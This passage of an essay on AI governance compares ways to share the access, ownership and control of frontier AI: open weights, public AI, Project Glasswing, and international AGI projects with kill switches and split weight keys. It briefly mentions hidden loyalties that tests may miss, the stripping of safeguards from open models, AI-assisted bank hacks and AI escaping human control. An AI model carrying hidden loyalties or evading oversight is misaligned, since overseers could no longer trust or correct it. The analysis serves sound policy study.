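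Nathan Gardels, in *Pope Leo*, reads the encyclical as a case for giving people capital from the start instead of taxing its owners later. Shares in AI companies would give people a more secure claim to the profits than welfare payments, which a government could cut, but wouldn't necessarily give them any control. Even if members of the public owned nearly all of Anthropic's ordinary shares, the founders would still have 50.1% of the votes on almost everything.

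## Sharing access to the technology

People can use an AI model without owning a share of the company that built it. A developer can publish the weights, a public body can run a model for everyone, or a developer can give access only to users it chooses. These methods differ in who can use the model, who can withdraw access, and how much of its advantage the front-runner loses.

### Bostrom on openness

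Bostrom analysed openness in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, before companies began publishing the weights of large language models. He thought openness would probably make it harder to get very advanced AI to do what its designers intend, and would have mixed effects on getting the people who control it to use it for the common good.

Openness makes AI harder to control because it shrinks the leading developer's lead over its competitors. Suppose a safety method takes six months to build and test once the rest of a system is ready. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still be ahead, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken if it did. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. With enough developers near the frontier, Bostrom expected at least one of them to skip the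 safeguards.

A closer race also makes it less likely that one group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, which was one of Elon Musk's reasons for helping to found OpenAI. If everyone has the same algorithms, chips matter more. Bostrom thought this would tend to favour existing governments and wealthy people, because money buys chips more reliably than it buys scientific breakthroughs. But if the world had plenty of chips and advanced AI needed only one more idea, a small group could add that idea to everyone else's published work and win the race.

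Some people hope that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubted that they would, partly because developers working from the same published code might all copy the same flaw.

He was writing mainly about source code and research. Publishing weights gives people a finished model, but not necessarily the knowledge to make the next one. A rival can run the model, modify it and train another on its answers, but still has to work out for itself how to advance beyond it. Open weights therefore probably narrow the gap between competitors less than open research would. But they also give the model's capabilities to anyone with enough chips, including criminals, on the day of release.

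### Open weights in practice

The companies with the strongest models keep their weights secret, so most of the developers that publish theirs are trying to catch up. Their releases help everyone who is further behind, though they don't bring the developers level with the front-runner. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, frontier models can complete tasks 64 times as long as those a country can complete with two-year-old models. An open-weight model that trails by six months would reduce that factor to 2.8. To use the model widely, the country would still need its own chips or a foreign company willing to rent them.

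Nobody can take back a downloaded model. When Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026, its customers had no copies to use instead, but a business running an open-weight model on its own chips could have kept using it. In Pettit's terms, the developer of an open-weight model has no power to interfere with the people who already have it, so it also can't stop any who turn out to be dangerous.

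*Beijing's AI Playbook* (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, November 2026) explains that American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. The committees' Republican chairs investigated for seven months, concentrating on the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

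According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how many businesses use these models.

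The chairs compare the Chinese models to telephone network equipment from China's Huawei. Small American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs warn that removing Chinese models could also take years and cost billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). They want the United States to develop open models that can compete.

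The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States and doesn't need Alibaba's help to keep it working. The committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, which would be inconvenient, but no Chinese company can force DoorDash to replace it.

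The House committees have a better argument about future models. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Bostrom pointed out that a company may give software away to sell something that goes with it. A business that has built its products around Qwen could keep its copy, but that copy would soon be out of date, and the next version might be expensive or unavailable.

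The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. This is the danger of hidden loyalties again, and it applies to American models too. Outsiders can at least examine published weights as closely as they like, although they might still miss a well-hidden loyalty.

Chinese industry experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the investigation politically driven and said that restrictions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, so it has its own reasons to object. But the experts' point about costs is hard to dispute, because the chairs themselves say that American developers don't offer a good enough alternative at the price.

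The strongest evidence against open weights concerns hacking. In September 2026, an American AI company reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. According to the committees, anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing time.

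Their report also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks might have succeeded without it, since skilled hackers broke into banks long before they had AI. But a company that runs a closed model can watch for this kind of use and close the account, whereas the developer of a downloaded model may never know the attack took place.

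A developer that withholds a dangerous model can delay such attacks only until someone else publishes a similar one. This limits what one cautious company can achieve, as Bostrom feared, but a delay of a few months is still useful if people use it to prepare.

### Public AI

Published weights are of little use to people who have no chips and don't know how to install a model. Supporters of public AI want public institutions to run models for these people, much as they run libraries. *Public AI*, a white paper by the Public AI Network (2024), sets out the idea and proposes three essential features.

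Public access means that everyone can use the most important AI capabilities free or at cost. The network points out that publishing code may not achieve this, because language, distance and poverty also keep people out. Under public accountability, the public has ultimate control, and developers must change direction in response to its objections. The network's example of a public technology institution is the BBC, whose charter gives it a public mission instead of a duty to make profits. Lastly, the models and data should be permanent public goods, with lasting funding and protection against later private takeover.

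A public service could also help people who never use it. If an AI company doubled its prices or let its model get worse, customers could switch to the public one, so the company would have less power over them. But this works only if the public model is good enough to switch to. Public control is also hard to guarantee. The government that pays for the service could cut its budget or press it to favour the ruling party, and in an autocracy "public" AI might belong to the ruler.

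Some public AI already exists. Singapore's SEA-LION project makes free models for languages that commercial developers neglect. Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released a fully open model, Apertus, in September 2025. Taylor and Tan describe in *Public AI is the new multilateralism* how a non-profit called the Public AI Inference Utility lets people around the world use Apertus over the internet. Public and private computing centres in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia share the work of running it.

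No single host can end this service. If one withdrew its chips, the others could continue, and anyone could use the published weights to set up a new service. Amazon, one of the hosts, is an American company and might have to obey a US government order, but the Swiss and Australian national computing centres would not.

Apertus is a long way behind the frontier. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the words and parts of words that models process. By a standard rule of thumb, the training took about 6 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the 10^26 that Kaplan gave as an upper limit for most of the Claude models released in 2026. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the final training run would have cost roughly $10 million, about a fiftieth of the projected cost of the leading run in 2025. Taylor and Tan accept that middle powers still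 have to close the gap with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which both date from August 2025.

Public bodies can more easily afford to run models than to train the best ones. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had one H100 for every 1,150 users. At $2.50 an hour per chip, that comes to about $19 per user per year. Switzerland could provide a similar service to its nine million people for about $170 million a year, although agents that worked for hours would cost much more. A single leading training run in 2028 is projected to cost $6.6 billion, or more than $700 for every person in Switzerland.

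The Public AI Inference Utility also serves open models built by others. A public service like this could run the best open-weight models and stay within several months of the frontier, but it would depend on companies, most of them Chinese, to keep releasing their models. To avoid that dependence, Taylor and Tan want middle powers to train models together, which would mean sharing ownership as well as access.

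In The Technium's *Public Intelligence*, the writer Kevin Kelly describes a more ambitious system that might exist in fifty years. It would be an AI made of many AIs, just as the internet is a network of networks. Anyone could connect a model without asking permission, and the system would send easy questions to some models and hard ones to others. Kelly would like it to learn from all the world's books, in every language, and from sensors in farms, rivers and cities. People would pay for what they used, as they do for internet access, and light use would be almost free.

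Kelly says no such system exists. Building it would require common technical standards, new ways to train models across many scattered devices, and laws that recognise an AI commons. He suggests that Estonia, Finland and New Zealand could try it first. He also thinks AI naturally tends towards monopoly, because a popular model learns from its users, improves and attracts more users.

If Kelly's system worked, no company or government could cut people off from it. But it isn't obvious that connecting thousands of modest models would produce a very capable one. Ordinary machines can pass messages over the internet, but they would be poorly suited to frontier training. A system that anyone can join must also cope with people who contribute false information or dangerous models. And because users would pay for larger amounts of intelligence, a rich company could still buy far more than a village.

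Public AI could therefore weaken a front-runner's hold over its customers quite soon, but neither Apertus nor Kelly's proposal would do much about a military lead.

### Project Glasswing

Selective release means giving a capability to chosen users under conditions and withholding it from others. The main example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026 after training Claude Mythos Preview. The company believed that models like this could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let attackers crash a machine by connecting to it. Mythos also found a flaw in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

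Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and wanted organisations that maintain important software to repair it first. Its eleven launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

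The company later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic öffnet Mythos für 150 weitere Organisationen* (2026). In October it moved the partners into a wider programme, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

### How many flaws people have repaired

Anthropic (2026) publishes totals for 2 November on its disclosure dashboard. They cover the flaws that Claude models found in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and use.

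| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a published repair | 629 |

The number reported includes some that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an outside review.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts fewer repairs, 217, because it includes only flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that maintainers had received reports of another 4,866. On these figures, they had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are part of the 629, which also include repairs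 that the ledger doesn't yet mark as fixed. The 629 are about 12% of the reported flaws.

The two counts give different impressions of progress. VulnCheck found only 15 more flaws marked as fixed since early September. But *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's totals from May, when maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%. The share repaired has since doubled, even though the number of reports has more than tripled. Neither count includes repairs that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners made to their own software, so the project has probably achieved more than the public figures show. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and Anthropic sells the model, so both have an interest in how people read the numbers.

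Some reports also waste maintainers' time. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still undecided. Anthropic's outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the possible flaws they examined, but they examined only a sixth of the total, and the 94% includes real flaws that maintainers did not intend to fix.

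Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company doesn't have enough people to check everything its models find. People, rather than AI, now limit how fast the work can go. The company's free service, launched in October, scans software for maintainers who request it. This may find flaws sooner, but it leaves more of the checking to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

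VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number could also mean that the early warning worked, because maintainers fixed flaws before attackers could use them.

Defenders had only a short head start. By the time Zhipu's comparable model appeared in September, the ledger listed about 200 flaws as fixed. Maintainers will also have little time to fix newly discovered flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to wait 30 days before publishing the details of a serious flaw, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Publication puts pressure on maintainers to act, but it also helps attackers if the flaw isn't fixed yet.

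### Who decides who is protected

Some of Glasswing's benefits are widely shared. When a partner repairs a web browser or the core of the Linux operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, which makes the repairs a public good. But access to Mythos is a club good, limited to members, who choose what to examine. A hospital in Kenya that relies on software from a small local company may therefore get no help. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, so its rivals had reason to wonder why they had to wait.

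Governments had to ask for access too. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not among the first partners. According to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, no European law could make Anthropic admit ENISA, so the agency negotiated for weeks before gaining access on 1 June. Less than two weeks later, the American export order ended that access. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept their access to the preview version.

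The US government had already tried to influence the choice of members in April, when the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to expand the project to about 120 organisations. According to *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, a newsletter that summarises a Wall Street Journal report, officials objected because they feared misuse and thought Anthropic had too few chips to serve so many companies without slowing down the government's own use.

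Anthropic defended its caution by saying, "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now." That was reasonable in April, since releasing Mythos to everyone would have helped attackers before most software had been repaired. Somebody had to choose quickly, and no public body was ready to do it. But as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* points out, this meant a private company decided who got the model. OpenAI gave a wider range of verified users access to its cyber capabilities, so these decisions also depend on which company makes them.

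Glasswing is therefore a way of sharing protection, but under private control. People who are left out can't appeal, and Anthropic or the US government can remove members. Anthropic also has a list of confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had time to report. Nobody has accused the company of misusing this knowledge, but outsiders have to trust that it won't. Published admission rules, a right of appeal and independent checks on how members use the model would make outsiders less dependent on Anthropic's goodwill. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with representatives from government and industry, might eventually take over large security projects like this one. To protect people outside the United States, that body would need some way to keep working if the US government ordered it to stop.

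The project leaves Anthropic's lead over its competitors intact, because the company keeps the weights and gains experience and customers. But a hacking model is less useful against patched software, whether the attacker is a criminal, China or the United States. Helping others defend themselves can therefore reduce the power that a lead in AI brings, even if the leader never shares its model.

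## Sharing ownership and control of its development

Even generous access to a model leaves its developer deciding what to build next and how fast. Several groups have therefore proposed sharing the development of frontier AI itself, mostly with AGI in mind. The table compares their designs with a project that one country runs alone.

| Design | Who decides | Who profits | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
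| American national project | The US government | The United States and its contractors | The president, Congress and the courts |
| CERN-like laboratory | Member governments | Members, if it earns anything | Members acting together |
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States, with allied consent on major questions | Investors, plus a small share for other countries | The United States, or allies with kill switches |
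| Airbus for AI | The joint company's managers | The states and companies that invest | Governments that pay for it, or the suppliers of its chips |
| Oxford blueprint | Appointed leaders whom member states oversee | Members, perhaps in line with what they contribute | Governments that pay for it, or the suppliers of its chips |
| Open global investment | Company boards, within the host country's laws | Shareholders worldwide and the host country's tax office | The host government, and perhaps a group of foreign ones |

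### A national project or a world laboratory

Supporters of a national project usually picture something like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends several internal checks for such a project. Specialist auditors would supplement ordinary government oversight, and a risk team separate from the managers would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. A geopolitics division would prepare for emergencies such as the theft of the model weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

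These precautions are sensible, but they would offer little protection if the president led the power grab, because everyone carrying them out would work for the same government. The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until after President Roosevelt died.

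CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a common model for an international AI project. Its member governments share the costs, and each has one vote on its council. Some proposals for a "CERN for AI" cover only safety research. *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear* describes a more ambitious one, the Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would run the world's only advanced AI facility. Governments would ban anyone else from doing high-risk AI research.

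MAGIC would depend on that ban, because the existing laboratories could otherwise keep operating. Bostrom doubts that any such laboratory could currently be large enough to get far ahead of the companies. He also thinks the laboratory would struggle to keep secrets, since its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. CERN doesn't have this problem, because its physics results would do little harm if stolen. A rule of one vote per country would also give the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips, the same voting power as Slovakia.

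### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

Intelsat, which owned the first global network of communications satellites, solved that last problem by giving some members more votes than others. MacAskill and Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In April 1961, two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. The suggestions he accepted included a global satellite network. American officials wanted to win over developing countries, and they feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network that served only rich countries.

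In August 1962, Congress authorised a private company, COMSAT, to set up the network with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Members invested money and paid to use the satellites. In return, they received a share of the profits and free access to the technology.

Votes depended on each country's expected use of the network, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with just over 60% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that it would always have at least 50.5%. However, fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. On budgets, launches and a few other matters, the requirement fell to 8.5% after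 60 days, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share of the votes at 40%, ended COMSAT's management of the system after a transition that lasted until 1979, and made it easier for countries to set up regional networks. The Soviet Union's rival organisation, Intersputnik, stayed small, but regional satellites and fibre-optic cables eventually took much of Intelsat's business. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

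The history of Intelsat shows that a country with a large lead in a strategic technology may choose to share it. The United States could have built the satellite network alone. European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realised that their technology wasn't good enough. Intelsat also shows that governments can set up such an organisation within two years, and that the leading country may later accept a minority of the votes.

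Intelsat is much weaker evidence about AGI. Sharing was part of the satellite network's purpose, because a telephone call needs somebody at the other end and the United States wanted credit for including poorer countries. A military lead in AI, by contrast, disappears if rivals get the same technology. The American armed forces kept their own satellites for secret communications, and no member could have used Intelsat's satellites to conquer the others. The United States therefore gave up little power when its share of the votes fell to 40%.

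MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that AGI would matter far more to armed forces than satellites did, but they think a small group of trusted allies could still share it. They add that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, since Taiwan makes the chips and the Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking machines.

### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes a project with nine founding members. They would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join later. Members would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would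 ban frontier training outside the project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

| Shareholder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
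| Non-founding members, including companies | 23% |

A country outside the project stays in good standing if it doesn't attack members or train very large models without permission. These countries share the 10%, half in equal amounts and half in proportion to population. If the project made a profit of $10 trillion a year and every country qualified, the half based on population would come to about $60 per person worldwide. The other half would give each of about 190 countries $2.6 billion, which is less than $2 per person in India and about a quarter of a million dollars per person in Tuvalu.

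With 52% of the votes, the United States would win every ordinary vote by itself. Major decisions, such as what goals developers give the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The other members together would have only 48% of the votes, so they could not pass a major decision without the United States.

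Any four founders could block a major decision, however few shares they owned. They could therefore stop the United States from deploying a model they considered dangerous. They could not order a pause in training, but the safety policy that training follows would need two-thirds of the votes to pass.

The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix gives the allies less protection than this, because it doesn't require six founders to agree. The United States could overrule all eight other founders if it persuaded non-founding members with another 14.7% of the votes. It might not even need those members, because its portion of the votes rises when other shares carry none. Companies can buy some of the 23%, but their shares carry no votes. The 10% for countries in good standing may carry no votes either, since the treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership.

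| Shares without votes | American share of the votes |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 58% |
| The 23%, if companies bought all of it | 68% |
| Both | 78% |

In the last two cases, the United States would have more than two-thirds of the votes and could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. A fixed cap on its votes, like the one in Intelsat's permanent agreements, would prevent this.

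The ban on outside training would also let a company build frontier models without asking anyone. Members would need permission only for training runs of more than 10^27 operations, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than a tenth of that. The project could lower the threshold, but it would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

### What the safeguards add

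Enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, so the United States could break the rules and veto any response. MacAskill therefore adds technical safeguards that don't depend on a vote.

The founders would encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that reading them required six founders to agree. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing as one method. In a simple version that requires two countries, suppose the secret key is 5, the height at which the line y = 3x + 5 crosses the vertical axis. Each country receives a different point on the line, such as (1, 8), (2, 11) or (3, 14). Any two countries can draw the line through their points and find the 5. A single country learns nothing about the key, because lines through its point can cross the axis at any height. To require six countries, the founders would use a curve that takes six points to identify.

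This protects the weights only in storage. A data centre has to decrypt a model to run it, unless its chips have special protection, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. The United States could also train a replacement, because the project would probably hire American companies, whose staff would know the methods. About 300,000 H100s could perform 10^27 operations in three months, and the United States has more than ten million H100-equivalents.

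The founders would also have kill switches for the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to take the centres over after creating AGI. MacAskill thinks the Americans might reject the kill switches. He mentions a milder alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

Bostrom describes a switch that no single country could misuse. Each country regularly sends the data centres a signed message, and the computers run only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the project by withholding theirs. Cutting the cables would also stop the computers, though engineers with physical control of the chips might find a way to disable the message requirement.

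Neither safeguard could stop the United States from using American chips outside the project, but together they would make a takeover much harder to hide. A president who wanted sole control would have to seize data centres or start a large rival project, and the allies would probably notice while they could still withhold chipmaking equipment. Open defiance is also easier to resist, because people can see that others are alarmed too. This protection lasts only until AGI makes the United States independent of the allies.

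The treaty's timetable could put the allies at a disadvantage. The treaty is interim, and members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's European members accepted American control at first partly because they expected to have more bargaining power later. But during an intelligence explosion, five years might bring fifty years of technological progress, and the United States could end up so far ahead that it had no reason to bargain. The allies would be wiser to settle the permanent rules before AGI existed.

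### Laboratories run by middle powers

Countries that don't want to depend on American restraint could build a laboratory without the United States. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes modelling it on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. In the late 1960s, Europe's manufacturers were too small and divided to compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, so France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, combined their efforts. Governments supplied money and promised to buy the aircraft. Each country specialised in particular parts, such as the wings in Britain and the tail sections in Spain.

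The AI version would be a "Public AI Company" that combined existing national laboratories and firms, such as France's Mistral. The partners would share the cost of pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. National organisations would then adapt the model to local languages and needs. Each would own and run its version, as airlines do with the aircraft they buy from Airbus, so a member that later quarrelled with the others would keep its model.

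Tan and colleagues reject the CERN approach because they think research consortia divide limited money among too many research agendas and have little reason to make something people want to use. They propose a company instead, with managers making the commercial decisions. It would have no permanent national quotas and would close if it missed its targets. Member states would still have to resist favouring their own firms, which Tan and colleagues recognise as a serious danger.

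The project could start with ten people, three months and about $150,000 of computing time, using existing open models. This would be a cheap way to test whether the partners can work together, though it would not produce a frontier model. Even a good model might struggle to find users. In mid-2025, ChatGPT had about 80% of the world market for consumer chatbots, and Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market in France.

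The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative published in November 2025, is more ambitious and aims to reach the frontier within a few years. Appointed leaders would run a few central facilities, and member states would oversee them without approving every decision. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive licences in return. The founders would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally, publish them or combine these approaches.

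The blueprint relies partly on five European "gigafactories", which should each have at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027. If each chip were as powerful as an H100, that would be 500,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of what OpenAI was using in December 2025. Newer chips are faster than an H100, but OpenAI will also have many more chips by then. Much like China, middle powers would have enough chips to train a large model but not to run as many experiments as their rivals.

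Abecassis and colleagues also hope to attract talented researchers. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have already moved to America, so the partnership would have to persuade many of them to leave well-paid jobs. Both proposals depend on buying foreign chips, which gives the US government a way to stop them.

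A laboratory run jointly by middle powers could be useful even if it were behind American developers, as long as the gap was only a few months, because its members would have an alternative if an American company or the US government cut them off. But it would also add another developer near the frontier, so the leaders might feel less able to slow down for safety work.

### Open global investment

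Bostrom would leave AGI development to one or more companies and let people all over the world buy shares in them. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could ban a product or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise them. To make that promise more believable, the companies could put some of their data centres abroad and give foreign governments the kind of shared kill switch described above.

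The plan's great advantage is that it needs no new organisation. Anyone with enough money can already buy shares in Google's parent company, and Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Company law is well established, whereas nobody has tested an AGI treaty. Bostrom hopes that owning shares would lead powerful people in many countries to defend the companies' independence. China might still want its own AGI, but its leaders and investors would have less to lose if an American company succeeded first.

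### Comparing inequality

Bostrom argues that open investment would be less unequal than a nationalised American project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

Suppose Americans, who make up 4.2% of humanity, own the project in equal shares and everyone else owns none of it. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 100%. The region under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so its area, B, is 0.021. The Gini coefficient is therefore 1 − 2B = 0.958, or about 0.96.

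For open investment, Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient of global share ownership, which he roughly estimates at 0.90 to 0.92. He starts from the coefficient for all wealth, about 0.89, and adjusts it upwards because rich people own an especially large part of the world's shares.

These figures support Bostrom's case about profits, and taxes on the companies could spread the money further. But the figures don't measure control of AGI. Bostrom's own example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. If 1% of the shares were special, their holders would receive 1% of the profits and have 91% of the votes. Changing the number of votes per share would not change the Gini coefficient for profits. Bostrom wants both votes and profits to be widely spread, but companies often separate them, as Anthropic has done by giving its founders half the votes for about a tenth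 of the shares.

Even if every share had one vote, control would not divide as neatly as money. Someone who owns 51% of a company gets 51% of the dividends but can win every vote. The US government would also make the laws under either plan, and foreigners can't vote in US elections.

The Gini coefficient also does not show which people are left with nothing. Someone with no savings would own no part of AGI under either arrangement, unless a government or charity bought shares for them, as Bostrom suggests. A pension fund could give millions of people a small stake, though the fund's managers would probably vote on their behalf.

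### Criticisms of open investment

Some critics doubt that governments would leave such valuable companies alone. China restricts foreign investment and tightly controls its own firms, and even an American promise might not last. Bostrom replies that this affects how likely governments are to adopt the plan, not whether it would be good. He adds that investors still buy large amounts of American government debt, so they must expect the United States to keep its commitments.

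The first reply doesn't help much, since an important part of his case is that the plan is practical. The second is weak evidence, because a government would gain far more by seizing AGI than by refusing to repay its bonds. In June 2026, the Trump administration ruled out mandatory licensing, and ten days later it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

Others object that open investment would change too little. It would not by itself stop criminals from misusing AI or AI from escaping human control, and it would not bring about a pause. Bostrom answers that governments can add rules against misuse and loss of control, but he accepts that people who want a pause need a different plan.

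Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currencies, objects that the plan would reward AI executives and early investors for putting humanity at risk. Bostrom replies that no country currently taxes people for increasing the risk of extinction, and that it might be wrong to punish people afterwards for responding to existing incentives. He prefers to rely on moral praise and blame. He says his plan is compatible with higher taxes, but not with taxes close to 100%. This is a fair answer about past investments, but a government could announce a tax on future ones, so that investors would know the terms before taking the risk.

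### The danger of a joint monopoly

MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would both try to create a monopoly, and open investment could do so if governments backed a single company. The main attraction of a monopoly is that a project with no close competitor would have time for safety work. But a group of countries with the only frontier project could gain the same decisive advantage that they feared one country would gain alone. *AI centralization and the One Ring* raises this worry but allows that a single project may be the best available option.

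Countries outside the group would be in a weak position. MacAskill would offer them cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that fell out of good standing would lose all of this and could not trade in AI products. China could buy shares and join, but it would not be a founder and would have no kill switch. If the project became powerful enough, its members would dominate outsiders in Pettit's sense, whatever they had promised.

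Members would also face dangers from within. The United States could ignore the treaty. The company that built the AI could also give it a hidden loyalty, since it would understand the AI better than the governments did. MacAskill wants the treaty to forbid AI that is loyal to one person or country, but if the project had absorbed all the leading developers, few outsiders could check whether it had complied.

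Forethought's work on world government favours a coalition of democracies under temporary rules, assuming that a single project will come first. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, also from Forethought, concludes that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is very uncertain. MacAskill still tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but he has become more hesitant since first drafting the plan, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

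Suppose that five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Merging them into one equally careful project would reduce the total risk from 4.9% to 1%. The merger would be worthwhile only if it added less than 3.9 percentage points to the risk of something equally bad, such as a permanent dictatorship. The choice is difficult because nobody can estimate either risk that precisely, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought centralised power and competition were about equally likely to cause a catastrophe.

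A monopoly would be less dangerous if it covered less of AI development. Under one proposal in the Forethought series, an international project would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to automate AI research. Companies could freely build AI for uses such as forecasting, if it is technically possible to separate these from the dangerous capabilities. Alternatively, the joint project could do only the pre-training, and competing companies could turn its models into products. The project could not then charge the whole world monopoly prices or choose how people used AI, although its staff would still have the most powerful models before anyone else.

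Governments could also give outsiders some power over the project. Under Bostrom's kill-switch scheme, for instance, China and India could hold keys alongside the founding members. Neither could stop the project alone, but they could with enough other keyholders, which would protect them better than a promise. The United States would probably object that its rivals might try to sabotage the project. Requiring many keys to stop it would reduce that danger but also make the outsiders' keys less useful to them.

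## The political conditions for domination and for sharing

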